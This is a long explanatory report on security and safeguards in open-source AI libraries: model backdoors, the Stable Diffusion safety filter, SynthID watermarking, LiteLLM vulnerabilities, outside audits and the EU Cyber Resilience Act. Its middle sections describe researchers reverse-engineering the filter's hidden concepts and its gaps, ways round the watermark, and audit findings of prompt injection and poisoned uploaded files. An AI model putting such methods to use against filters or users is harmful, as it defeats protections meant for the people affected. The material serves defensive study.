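Exact repetition is difficult because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order. The software that makes results from vLLM and training libraries match to the last bit removes much of this variation, but usually slows them down. It also makes numerical comparison far more useful, because any difference then means that something is wrong, and developers don't have to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

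Comparing two programs works best when different people wrote them. Two copies of the same library will agree even if both contain the same bug or malicious code, and vLLM and SGLang have shared code in the past. A slow, simple version of the model that a few people have checked carefully would be a better reference than another fast server.

Testers can use behavioural evaluation without knowing which part of the software failed. It works better if developers run it both during training and on the finished service. An automatic check of a few outputs every hour would probably have stopped OpenAI's faulty run within hours. But evaluating Claude's weights on one type of chip could have missed a compiler bug that affected only another type.

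### Has anyone done this deliberately?

None of the library attacks described so far, including those on Ray and LiteLLM, involved a confirmed change to a model. Arif and colleagues list several real attacks and flaws in machine learning software, including the 2022 compromise of PyTorch's nightly builds, but none involved a deliberately altered model. These accounts do not come from a systematic search, so a public case may exist elsewhere.

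One explanation is that few attackers want to alter models. A stolen key to a cloud account is worth money the same day, whereas a backdoor in a stranger's model may never be useful. Another is that such attacks go unnoticed. Victims often discover stolen keys when the thief uses them, but a backdoor can stay unused for years.

A simple calculation shows how much the chance of discovery matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that such an attack has happened, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard of it if it had. Hearing nothing should barely change their estimate:

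(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 18%

If the public would have heard of an attack 90% of the time, the estimate should fall from 20% to about 2%. The 20% is only illustrative, and nobody knows the real chance of discovery. That chance is probably high for a crude attack on a popular library, since many users would see their models fail. It is probably much lower for a well-hidden backdoor, because even the bugs at Anthropic, which nobody was trying to hide, took weeks to track down.

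## The Stable Diffusion safety checker: a safeguard shipped in a library

Some libraries include safeguards, which are features meant to prevent harmful use of an AI system. A well-known example is the safety checker in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio. The checker examines each picture the Stable Diffusion model produces and blacks out any that look sexually explicit.

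People who use the original Stable Diffusion model get the checker by default, but several newer models in the library come without it. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a different safeguard, a hidden watermark for text, which developers have to turn on themselves.

### How the image filter works

The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into long lists of numbers called embeddings. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with their captions, so a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" get similar embeddings. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the steps from the source code:

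1. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the user's prompt.
2. CLIP calculates the picture's embedding.
3. The filter compares it with 17 stored embeddings, each of which represents an unwanted concept.
4. If the picture is too similar to any of these concepts, the user gets a black image instead.

The filter measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

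The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the embeddings' lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0.

Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold. Three more embeddings represent children, and if a picture is close to any of them, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds. Suppose a concept has a threshold of 0.20 and a picture scores 0.19. The picture would normally pass, but if it also seemed to show a child, the threshold might drop to 0.18 and the filter would block it.

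### What Rando and colleagues found in 2022

Stable Diffusion's developers published the filter's code but stored the concepts only as embeddings, which people can't read. The researchers ran likely words through CLIP and compared the results with the stored embeddings. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two.

All 17 concerned nudity or sex. The filter did not cover violence or gore, so it let through violent pictures, including some of children. It also did not stop users from making realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited at the time on its rival service, DALL·E.

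The filter was unreliable even with sexual content. It missed about half of the explicit pictures generated from one prompt. It also blocked 8 of 15 pictures generated from a prompt for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, though none of them was explicit. It blocked none when the prompt replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". This test was too small to estimate how often the filter makes mistakes, but it shows that CLIP had learned an odd association that nobody had checked for.

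The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the concepts to spare users from explicit material. The researchers considered this a valid reason but thought the drawbacks outweighed it. Someone building a picture app for children, for example, could easily have assumed that a "safety checker" would block violence, and there was no documentation to show that it didn't.

LAION, a group that helped create Stable Diffusion, had a readable list of the concepts in one of its repositories. But nothing in the filter's code pointed to it, and the developers did not mention it when someone asked about the hidden concepts. The list also had five concepts in the special category, while the filter used only three.

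The filter was partly a product of haste. Stability AI announced a limited release of the model to researchers on 10 August 2022 and released it to the public 12 days later. The developers added the filter three days before the public release, so outsiders had almost no time to test it. Rando and colleagues recommended that developers publish the known failures of their safety filters, much as CVE records list software vulnerabilities, and name someone to receive reports.

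### What Diffusers includes now

Hugging Face's undated documentation page *Text-to-image* lists the checker as a component of the original Stable Diffusion pipeline, the code that takes a prompt and returns a picture. The pipeline's settings require a checker by default. The developers were still updating their Stable Diffusion tests in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so the pipeline and its checker are probably still in the library.

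Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor, has no safety checker in Diffusers. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion XL*, which documents version 0.38.0 of the library, does not list one, and a reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* confirms that the pipeline leaves it out. The pipeline can add an invisible watermark to its pictures, but by default it does so only if the user has installed a separate package. Users of Stable Diffusion 2.1 had to ask for help too, in the thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*

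Hugging Face's instructions for beginners have changed as well. An older version mentioned the checker and warned that the model could still produce harmful pictures. The current version, *Quickstart*, uses Qwen-Image, a model from Alibaba, and does not mention a checker. A beginner who follows it may never learn that Diffusers has one.

Safe Stable Diffusion, the library's other early safeguard, is slowly going out of use. It steers a picture away from unwanted content while the model is generating it, and users can choose from four strengths. Its list of unwanted content includes violence, hate, suicide and cruelty, so it covers much of what the checker misses. The maintainers no longer test this pipeline or accept changes to it, according to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*.

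The page advises anyone who has trouble with it to go back to an older version of Diffusers. Doing so could make a user's images safer but their computer less secure, because older versions may lack later security fixes. In October 2026, for instance, Hugging Face fixed a flaw that could be used to bypass `trust_remote_code`, the setting that keeps a stranger's model code from running.

Some newer models do come with a safeguard. Hugging Face's *Cosmos* documents pipelines for NVIDIA's models that generate video for training robots and similar machines, and these pipelines include NVIDIA's safety checker. The checker looks for banned words in the prompt and uses a language model to judge prompts that contain none. According to NVIDIA, a classifier then examines the finished video, and another tool blurs faces. NVIDIA's *Cosmos Guardrail* says the system is part of the company's pipelines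 and "cannot be disabled".

Hugging Face provides a place for a safety checker in Diffusers but does not apply one to every model, so whether a user gets a filter seems to depend mostly on the model's developer.

### SynthID Text: a watermark in Transformers

A watermark leaves a hidden pattern in a model's output so that someone can later tell it came from AI, but it does not block any output. In October 2024, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face released SynthID Text, a watermarking tool, in version 4.46.0 of Transformers (Hugging Face, *Introducing SynthID Text*, 2024).

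A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID Text makes this choice depend partly on a secret key and the preceding text. In a simplified version, it works like this:

1. The key and the preceding text give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1.
2. The software draws two tokens using the model's probabilities.
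3. It keeps the one with the higher score, or either one if they are tied.

If many tokens are equally likely, both draws will score 0 about a quarter of the time, so the chance of keeping a token that scores 1 is:

1 − (½ × ½) = ¾

A watermarked text of 200 tokens would then have about 150 that score 1, compared with about 100 in ordinary text. Someone with the key can recalculate the scores and check whether the total is above a threshold. Detection is impossible without the key, as Raschka (2026) points out in slides on watermarking. The method works poorly when the model is nearly certain of the next token, because both draws will usually be the same. A long essay is therefore easier to identify than a short factual answer.

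Transformers adds the watermark only if the developer supplies a setting for it when generating text (Hugging Face, *Generation features*). Google is the clearest example of large-scale use. Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May, five months before the Transformers release, that it was adding the text watermark to the Gemini app and website.

There seems to be no public figure for how many Transformers users turn on the watermark. Even if most did, a teacher or journalist could not check a text against all their different keys. A single key built into the library would solve that problem, but everyone could read it. The watermark is also missing from text generated with other software, such as vLLM, which has its own code for choosing tokens.

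### Arguments for safeguards in libraries

The main attraction of shipping a filter in a library is that one change can reach many users. A student building an app and a company building a website can both get a filter without writing one. Hugging Face's *Diffusers' Ethical Guidelines* says the project's members "hold a collective responsibility to our users" to anticipate and reduce risks. The company introduced these principles in *Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library* (2023), which said they should guide maintainers' technical decisions about outside contributions.

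But a shared filter's mistakes spread as widely as its benefits. Everyone who relied on the checker in 2022 had the same gap in coverage of violence, whereas ten separate filters would probably have had different gaps. A shared filter also reaches fewer people than the library does if it works with only some of the library's models.

Defaults matter most for people who don't intend harm. Someone who asks for a beach scene may get a nude picture by accident, and a filter that is already on can catch it. According to *Safety checking*, Replicate, a company that runs models for its customers, turns on a checker for pictures made through its website to protect users. SynthID in Transformers is off by default, so it mostly reaches developers who already care about watermarks. PyTorch's stricter loading had the same problem before it became the default, as did Ray's authentication.

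A safe default barely slows down people who intend to do harm, and they do the most damage, but accidental harm is still worth preventing. A bigger weakness in the argument for safe defaults is that nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many unwanted pictures the Stable Diffusion checker has stopped in ordinary use.

Rando and colleagues argue for safeguards that outsiders can inspect. They found the filter's gap in covering violence within about two months of the model's release because anyone could read the code and run the filter. They could not have studied DALL·E's filter in the same way, since OpenAI had not published the exact concepts it blocked.

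Openness also helps people who want to get around a filter. Rando and colleagues reply with an old principle of computer security, that a system should remain secure even when outsiders know how it works. They were able to recover the concepts themselves, which supports their argument, because hiding the list had kept it from honest developers but not from people willing to put in some effort. The principle allows only the key to be secret, so SynthID's method can be public as long as each operator's key stays private.

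### Arguments against

Anyone can change open-source code or use other software. In the Hugging Face discussion *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*, a commenter pointed out that the Stable Diffusion XL watermark depends on people using the Diffusers pipeline. Someone who wants to deceive others can choose a program that does not add a watermark.

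The NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement automatically ends a user's right to use a model if they bypass its guardrail without a similar one suited to their purpose. This gives a company with lawyers and customers a good reason to keep the guardrail. It will have little effect on an anonymous person making illegal pictures at home, who is already breaking more serious laws.

A filter shipped in a library also checks only the image, not how it will be used. The same nude drawing may be fine in an anatomy course and unacceptable in a children's game. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* stresses that harms depend on context and describes weighing each case separately, which a filter with 17 fixed concepts can't do.

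The usual solution is to supply the safeguard and let the operator decide when to use it. One example in LiteLLM's documentation sets up a check on whether a model's answer agrees with a company policy, and leaves it off by default so that the developer can choose when to run it. This allows for differences in context, but it doesn't protect operators who never think about whether they need the safeguard. A library could instead require the operator to choose a setting before it will run, much as Ray plans to do with authentication tokens. Operators could still choose badly, but they could not leave the safeguard off without deciding to.

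False alarms are another cost. The research paper *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which introduced the method behind Safe Stable Diffusion, used other classifiers to judge its pictures because the built-in checker had such a high rate of false alarms. Replicate also warns that its checker can be too restrictive. Even a fairly accurate filter will mostly block harmless pictures if few users make explicit ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are explicit, and the filter catches 90% of those but wrongly blocks 5% of the rest:

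wrongly blocked = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

rightly blocked = 0.90 × 100 = 90

About 85% of the blocked pictures would then be harmless. Users who keep getting black images for innocent prompts have a reason to switch to a version without the filter, where they also lose its protection against accidents. A user similarly complained that Stable Diffusion XL's watermark added visible noise to their pictures. These examples show that safeguards annoy people, but there is much less evidence of how many users leave because of them.

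Better filters would reduce the problem. *DiffGuard* (2024) found limitations in the filters that came with open image models on Hugging Face and proposed a text-based one. Maintainers could also publish each filter's error rates so that operators know how reliable it is.

Filtering also means that maintainers decide what people may see. After tracing how the checker works, the programmer Boykis (2022) concluded that content safety is still "a very human-judgment driven task", however impressive the model. Somebody had to choose the 17 concepts, leave out violence and set a threshold for each concept. Rando and colleagues worried that hidden concepts could also be used for censorship, since users can't easily tell what the filter is blocking.

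Even if the list is published, someone still has to decide what to filter. Leaving out the filter is also a choice, and it affects people who never agreed to it, such as someone whose face appears in a fake picture. Diffusers partly avoids this decision by letting each model's developer supply a checker. That is convenient for the maintainers and makes use of the developer's knowledge of the model, but a developer who wants many users has little reason to choose a strict filter.

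### When a safeguard exposes keys

A safeguard adds code to a system, and that code can have flaws. The safeguard often needs access to private information too, because it has to read a request to check it.

LiteLLM lets operators add guardrails that check requests and answers passing through the gateway. On 18 March 2026, six days before the first malicious releases, LiteLLM reported a bug in how it logged the guardrails' results. If an operator's own guardrail returned the whole request instead of just a verdict, LiteLLM logged all of it, including any API keys, in plain text, and other credentials sent with the request.

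Administrators could see the keys in LiteLLM's spending records, and so could anyone with access to the operator's monitoring system. The bug did not let outsiders into the gateway or change any model's answers. However, a company may let many employees read its monitoring data because it does not expect to find keys there.

Only operators who had added a guardrail could lose keys in this way, so trying to make a system safer put a company at more risk than doing nothing. LiteLLM rated the problem as high severity and could not say how long it had lasted. It told operators to upgrade to version 1.82.3 and replace any keys that might have reached the logs. A week later, because of the malicious releases, it advised operators to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier. For those with guardrails, that advice was safe only if they also stayed on 1.82.3 or later.

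LiteLLM had a similar flaw before. Aikido's *litellm is vulnerable to Information Disclosure* (2024) reports that versions up to 1.40.5 copied raw requests, which could include credentials, into the spending records. The developers fixed that leak in 2024 but did not strip the same kind of data from guardrail results.

A protection against such leaks caused a failure of its own in September 2026. LiteLLM keeps a record of each failed attempt to reach a model, and in August its developers began passing these records through code that masks credentials. The masking code made a full copy of each record, but every record contained a link to the list of earlier ones, so it copied the whole list too. The list roughly doubled in size with each retry. At that rate, 20 retries would make it about a million times larger:

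2²⁰ = 1,048,576

LiteLLM reported that one customer's servers ran out of memory and crashed repeatedly. The crashes happened only when the model provider and a database called Redis both had failures at the same time, so few customers were at risk. The developers had merged a fix two days before they marked the faulty version as stable, but had not included it in that version.

These bugs are a reason to test safeguards as carefully as any other code that handles keys, but they are weak evidence against having safeguards, because LiteLLM's ordinary features have also caused outages and leaks.

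### Library, model, service or hardware

Developers can put safeguards in several places, and each suits different threats.

| Place | Who controls it | What it can help prevent | What it does little about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Its maintainers, and anyone who runs a copy | Accidental harmful output and careless deployment | Deliberate misuse by someone running their own copy |
| Model | Its developer, and anyone who has the weights | Harmful requests, whichever library runs the model | Retraining by someone who has the weights |
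| Operator's service | The company that runs the model | Abuse by customers, including repeated attempts | Misuse of copies that run elsewhere |
| Hardware | The chipmaker and the owner of the machine | Theft of weights and tampering with server software | Harmful requests that look like ordinary calculations |

A developer can build a safeguard into the model itself by removing sensitive pictures from the training data. Rando and colleagues thought this would probably prevent misuse much better than any filter on the output, because the model would have less harmful material to imitate. The developer can also train a finished model to avoid certain content, but this may make it worse at following harmless prompts. Researchers at the University of Central Florida report on a Hugging Face model page that one earlier method reduced an image model's score for matching the details of a prompt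 by 6.2%. Their own method, SAGE, reduced it by 1.2%, and attempts to get unsafe pictures with SAGE in place succeeded only 1.2% of the time on average. The researchers had an incentive to choose tests that suited their method.

Unlike users of a library or an open model, customers of a hosted service can't change the code that handles their requests. The operator can also close an account that has sent a hundred suspicious prompts, a pattern that a filter judging one picture at a time would miss. Stable Diffusion XL has a safety checker on Replicate's website but not when loaded through Diffusers. However, a service protects people only as well as its operator wants it to, and a dishonest operator can leave every safeguard off.

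Hardware is better suited to controlling who runs a model, and where, than to checking what the model produces. Some server chips can provide a signed report of the software they have loaded, so a developer could refuse to send its weights to a machine with altered software. That would help against intrusions like those on Ray clusters, but not much against violent pictures, because a chip performs the same kinds of calculation whatever a picture shows.

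When someone runs an open image model on their own computer, no operator monitors the requests, and an ordinary graphics card does not check their purpose. Any safeguard therefore has to be in the model or the library. Removing harmful material from the training data would do more against deliberate misuse, because the user would have to train the model further to restore the ability to produce it. A library filter is easier to add and correct, and it can catch harmful images that users did not ask for from models that their developers will never retrain.

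## Patch the Planet and Alpha-Omega: outside security work for open-source projects

Many open-source maintainers have little time to look for flaws in their own code, so outside organisations have started to do it for them. Alpha-Omega, a project of the Linux Foundation, pays for audits and security staff. Patch the Planet, which the security company Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, provides engineers and AI models to projects that apply.

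Both programmes have found many flaws. But AI has made flaws much easier to find than to fix, and attackers can use AI to find them too. LiteLLM's developers have responded by first releasing their most serious fixes privately, which protects some users before others.

### What maintainers receive

Microsoft and Google provided the first $5 million for Alpha-Omega in 2022. It gives grants to important open-source projects and funds PyPI's security staff, whose work includes handling malicious packages.

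Patch the Planet began on 22 June 2026. OpenAI supplies its models, and Trail of Bits assigned its whole security research organisation to the first stage, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). The companies HackerOne and Calif help find flaws, sort reports and coordinate announcements. OpenAI did not give a budget at launch.

Maintainers apply through a short form. The first projects included the Python and Go programming languages and cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. An engineer spends a week on each selected project, looking for flaws and writing patches. Maintainers also get six months of ChatGPT Pro, and some get credits for using OpenAI's models in their development work. Maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to announce a flaw.

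OpenAI also benefits, because the programme advertises its cybersecurity models. Maintainers can judge the patches for themselves, but most of the published results come from the two companies that run the programme.

### Alpha-Omega's audit of 25 AI projects

In late 2024, Alpha-Omega funded the security company Ada Logics to audit 25 open-source AI projects, with support from the non-profit Open Source Technology Improvement Fund. Korczynski and Korczynski, who described the results for Ada Logics, chose the projects based on popularity, GitHub activity and relevance to AI development. The list included Ray, Transformers, Diffusers, Safetensors, llama.cpp and Ollama, but not PyTorch, vLLM or LiteLLM.

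The auditors did not contact the maintainers beforehand. They examined how each project handled changes, dependencies and security reports, then spent four hours reading its code. Four hours is very little for a large project, and the auditors treated it as a test of what a minimal effort would find. They found ten vulnerabilities specific to AI and reported them privately. They published examples of three kinds without naming the projects:

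- **Prompt injection:** A program put users' messages and its own instructions into one text, with markers to separate them. It did not remove these markers from users' messages, so an attacker could make a message look like one of the program's instructions.
- **Data taint:** Two programs downloaded data for training, or for a model to read, without checking that it was the data they expected. Someone who took over the server could have replaced it.
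- **Attacker-controlled hallucinations:** A program let people ask a model about files they had uploaded. An attacker who had written one of the files could make the model give harmful health advice or ignore the other files.

Developers can fix the prompt injection flaw by removing the markers from users' text. The problem with uploaded files is much harder to fix, because the auditors could not trace it to a specific line of code. They also knew of no mechanism that would prevent such attacks when only some files are harmful.

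The auditors found weaknesses in how nearly all the projects were run.

| Practice | Projects out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Published a policy for reporting security flaws | 9 |
| Used a tool that proposes dependency updates | 11 |
| Ran a security scanner on their own code | 6, only one of which scanned every change |
| Had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs | 2 |
| Had dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 20 |
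| Consistently had two maintainers approve each change | 0 |
| Verified the signature, checksum or provenance of downloaded data | 0 |

Five projects had at least 100 vulnerable dependencies, though in a few projects most of these were in example code that people would probably not use in a working system. The approval standard was demanding, since a project with one active maintainer can't meet it, but many projects sometimes accepted changes without any review.

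Twelve projects had no CVE from the previous two years, and the auditors found no sign that anyone had done security research on them. The lack of CVEs may only mean that nobody had looked for vulnerabilities. All these figures date from late 2024 and early 2025, and some projects may have improved since.

### What Patch the Planet found

Patch the Planet covered 19 projects in its first week. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 51 public reports of problems and 64 proposed changes, 37 of which maintainers had already accepted. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, fixed eight privately reported flaws within hours.

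Much of the speed came from AI. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how the model set up tests for about a dozen parts of zlib, a very common compression library, in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its own experts would have needed two to three weeks.

The engineers also built a system that takes an old CVE, works out the mistake behind it, and searches other code for similar mistakes. This kind of search could help find flaws that spread through copied code, such as the pickle flaw in inference servers.

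Some of the work protected the supply chain directly. The engineers added automatic security checks to the code for python.org and tightened the site's handling of release files. They also proposed a clearer confirmation message for PyPI administrators about to quarantine a package.

LiteLLM joined the programme later in 2026. Trail of Bits looked for new flaws in LiteLLM's code, sorted reports that independent researchers had already sent, and proposed patches. When the work ended, LiteLLM planned to release the fixes over three to four weeks. Most would be public from the start, but fixes for the most severe flaws would go to its private registry first.

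### More reports than patches

By early November 2026, Patch the Planet had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of them, or 23%. Another 207 patches were pending, and 1,376 confirmed issues had no patch yet, an average of 19 per codebase.

Some of the 1,376 problems were probably minor or very recent. But Patch the Planet has specialists who write patches, and it still found problems about three times as fast as it fixed them. A project that only receives bug reports will probably fall further behind.

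Maintainers also get reports from people who run an AI model on their code and send in whatever it finds. One told Trail of Bits that "countless people" had done this to their project and reported every small fault. Another complained that such reports usually described a real bug but were "almost always wrong about the security model" of the project. These comments come from a page promoting the programme, and the maintainers were comparing its reports favourably with others they receive.

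There seems to be no public count of AI-generated reports for PyTorch or vLLM. Counting published advisories would not give this number, because they leave out reports that a project rejected or has not finished investigating.

Project Glasswing may add to the load. The programme gave selected organisations early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at hacking, so that they could secure their software. Luta Security, which advises organisations on handling vulnerability reports, notes that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by the time of Anthropic's first update. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its open-source browser, Firefox. Mozilla employs engineers to do this work, but a library with two volunteer maintainers could take years to fix that many.

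Trail of Bits advises maintainers to remove duplicate reports with simple AI tools, which work well for this. Filtering out false alarms and correcting exaggerated severity ratings is harder, because models rate everything as critical unless someone gives them guidance. Documentation of what a project is meant to protect helps a great deal. For example, a model that doesn't know Ray runs users' code on purpose will probably report this as a critical flaw. Yet 16 of the 25 projects in Alpha-Omega's audit did not even have a policy for reporting flaws.

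### The LiteLLM flaw of April 2026

Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, or to work out how to exploit one after its maintainers announce it. The LiteLLM flaw CVE-2026-42208 shows how little time users may have to respond. The LiteLLM gateway checks the API key in each request, and an attacker without a valid key could send a specially written request that made this check read or change the gateway's database.

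An outsider reported the flaw through LiteLLM's paid bug bounty programme. LiteLLM released the fix before publishing the advisory, so users could upgrade as soon as they read it. According to SC Media, attackers were exploiting the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, directly targeting API keys and model provider credentials. A team that took 11 days to upgrade, the median in Liu and colleagues' survey of language model repositories, would have been at risk for more than nine days after the attacks began.

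Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig told SC Media that attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit vulnerabilities in 2025 and now take hours. Hanah-Marie Darley of the AI security company Geordie AI disagreed that the speed was new but thought the attacks had become more precise. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) describes an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public. These observations all come from companies that sell security products, and none shows that LiteLLM's attackers used AI.

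There is clearer evidence that AI can help someone find flaws in LiteLLM. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at the cloud security company Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to search LiteLLM's source code. They found that a made-up token could get past one of the gateway's login checks, and this worked on hundreds of public gateways. They also found that a logged-in user could take over the whole server through a feature for writing custom guardrails.

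The same researchers scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no key. Faster patching would not protect those gateways, because their owners had left them open.

### LiteLLM's private registry

In October 2026, LiteLLM tried giving enterprise customers a fix before announcing the flaw, which affected only systems with an enterprise licence. The flaw let anyone who could reach the gateway become its administrator and, with some settings, run code on the server. On 6 October, LiteLLM put fixed versions in a private package registry and began telling these customers how to get them. It released the fix and the advisory to everyone on 27 October.

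The registry exists because Jensen and colleagues now expect attacks to begin as soon as LiteLLM releases a fix. The April attacks only partly support this expectation. They began after the advisory, so they show that attackers respond quickly to announcements, but not that they were watching LiteLLM's releases.

Only enterprise customers could access the first registry. LiteLLM's enterprise licence is meant for teams with at least 100 users or ten AI applications in production, and the price depends on usage. Most LiteLLM users presumably don't have one. In late October the company was still "evaluating" how to support users of the free version. It has since opened a permanent registry.

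The October trial did not put users of the free version at risk because the flaw did not affect them, but future flaws may well affect everyone. If access to the registry is still limited to customers then, other users will keep running a vulnerable gateway without knowing that they should turn off a feature or take the gateway off the public internet.

As long as nobody else knows about the flaw, those users are no worse off than they were before LiteLLM found it. The danger is that someone else discovers it or that the secret gets out. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this each day. The chance that it happens during a period of secrecy is then:

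3 days: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

14 days: 1 − 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 13%

21 days: 1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19%

The 1% is only illustrative, but the length of the delay clearly matters. vLLM usually gives selected organisations a few days' notice. LiteLLM planned to keep its fix private for about two weeks but took three, because it struggled to reach every customer and make sure they had upgraded. If the flaw had affected everyone, all the other users would have stayed at risk until the slowest customers upgraded.

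Patch the Planet's work on PHP, a programming language used by most websites, shows that both dangers are real. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post of 21 October describes two months of private preparation to fix two critical flaws. Researchers at Calif found one with an OpenAI model, and Wiz independently discovered both. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the effort to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready almost succeeded but failed at the end. Many sites went offline as a precaution.

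Another weakness of a private registry is that every customer, and anyone who steals a customer's login, can compare the fixed version with the public one. LiteLLM delays the public release to prevent this comparison. The registry reduces the number of people who can make this comparison, but the protection weakens as more customers join.

The PHP effort also included companies such as Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and helped prepare defences before the announcement. Such early notice can protect people who have never paid the software's developers. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI later proposed for handling flaws found by AI, in which maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first. Maintainers usually know best who relies on their software. But LiteLLM's developers also sell licences, and early fixes give people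 another reason to buy one, so the company has an incentive to limit who else gets early notice.

Early private fixes seem reasonable for the few flaws that let a stranger take over a gateway, if the delay is short and has a fixed end. LiteLLM could also warn everyone on the first day that a serious fix is coming and suggest a temporary precaution that does not reveal the flaw. Attackers would then know there was a flaw to look for, but free users would have a chance to protect themselves.

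The registry also created a lot of work. During the trial, LiteLLM had to build, test and publish every release twice, and its release engineers spent most of three weeks adding fixes to older versions. The developers relaxed their approval rule during the trial, in the week of the malicious October release. Jensen and colleagues do not connect the trial with that decision, but the extra releases may have added to the pressure to relax the rule.

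### Do one-off audits last?

LiteLLM's experience suggests that one audit is not enough. After the malicious releases in March, the company hired the security firm Veria Labs to examine the gateway and fixed several flaws in version 1.83.0. That version still contained the flaw that attackers exploited in April. Wiz found more problems in September, and Trail of Bits found others after that. Each group may have looked at different parts of the code, and developers keep adding new code that no outsider has examined.

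A source code audit also misses problems outside the code. The October attacker used a leaked master key, which would have worked even if the gateway's code had no flaws.

Outside help lasts longer when it leaves behind tests that keep running. During Alpha-Omega's audit, Ada Logics wrote fuzz tests for one project and connected them to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs such tests continuously. The tests have since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of which affect security. Patch the Planet similarly leaves projects with new tests and automatic checks. Projects still need someone to fix the problems these tools find, and a week of an engineer's time does not meet that need.

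Neither programme changes who pays for security in the long run. OpenAI funds Patch the Planet for its own reasons, including publicity. It could stop at any time, and it may prefer projects that produce impressive results to those that need dull maintenance.

Permanent staff come closer to solving the problem. PyPI's security staff can improve its defences every year and already know the system well when an attack begins. Writing after the PHP emergency, Quintin (2026) argues in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that corporations should contribute both money and people to open-source projects. A salary still depends on a funder's goodwill, but it pays for the slow work of sorting reports and writing patches, which is now the scarcer part of security work.

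Funders could also make audits more useful by repeating them. The code review of all 25 AI projects took about 100 hours, so repeating it every year would cost little compared with what companies spend on AI. Each repeat would show which projects had adopted a security policy or started reviewing every change since the last audit.

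## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: legal duties for open-source software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the European market. It puts most of the responsibility on companies that sell products, even when the faulty code comes from a free library. Foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties, and most unpaid maintainers have none.

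Manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The Act is about security, so it does little about library faults that change a model's behaviour when no attacker is involved. The EU's AI Act covers some of those faults, but it places very few duties on the people who write open-source libraries.

### Whom the Act covers

The Act applies to software and hardware that can connect to a device or network, but only if someone supplies it in the EU as part of a commercial activity. Free software can still be commercial. The preamble to the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) gives several signs of commercial activity:

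- charging for the software, or charging more than cost for technical support
- using the software as a platform for selling other services
- requiring users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility
- accepting donations that exceed the cost of developing and providing the software

A manufacturer is a person or organisation that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. An open-source software steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that provides lasting support for specific open-source software meant for commercial use and keeps the project viable. The Act does not apply to people who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for.

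Company sponsorship, regular releases and code from company employees do not by themselves make a project commercial. This matters for PyTorch and vLLM, which depend heavily on all three.

Web services are mostly outside the Act too, as the French open-source entrepreneur Fermigier (2026) points out in *Cyber Resilience Act*. But if a product can't work without a server its manufacturer developed, the Act covers that server as well. A company that offers a chatbot only through a website is therefore probably outside the Act, but if it also offers a phone app, the Act may cover the inference servers behind the app.

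### Duties, penalties and dates

| | Manufacturers | Stewards | Unpaid maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Assess risks, ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and fix new flaws, normally for at least five years | Have a written security policy and cooperate with authorities | None |
| Reporting | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | The same, but only where their own work or systems are involved | Voluntary |
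| Highest fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |
| Start | Reporting in September 2026, the rest in December 2027 | December 2027 | Not applicable |

A manufacturer has to report when it learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. The report goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives the timetable:

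1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about it.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident.

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties apply even to products that were already on the market, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

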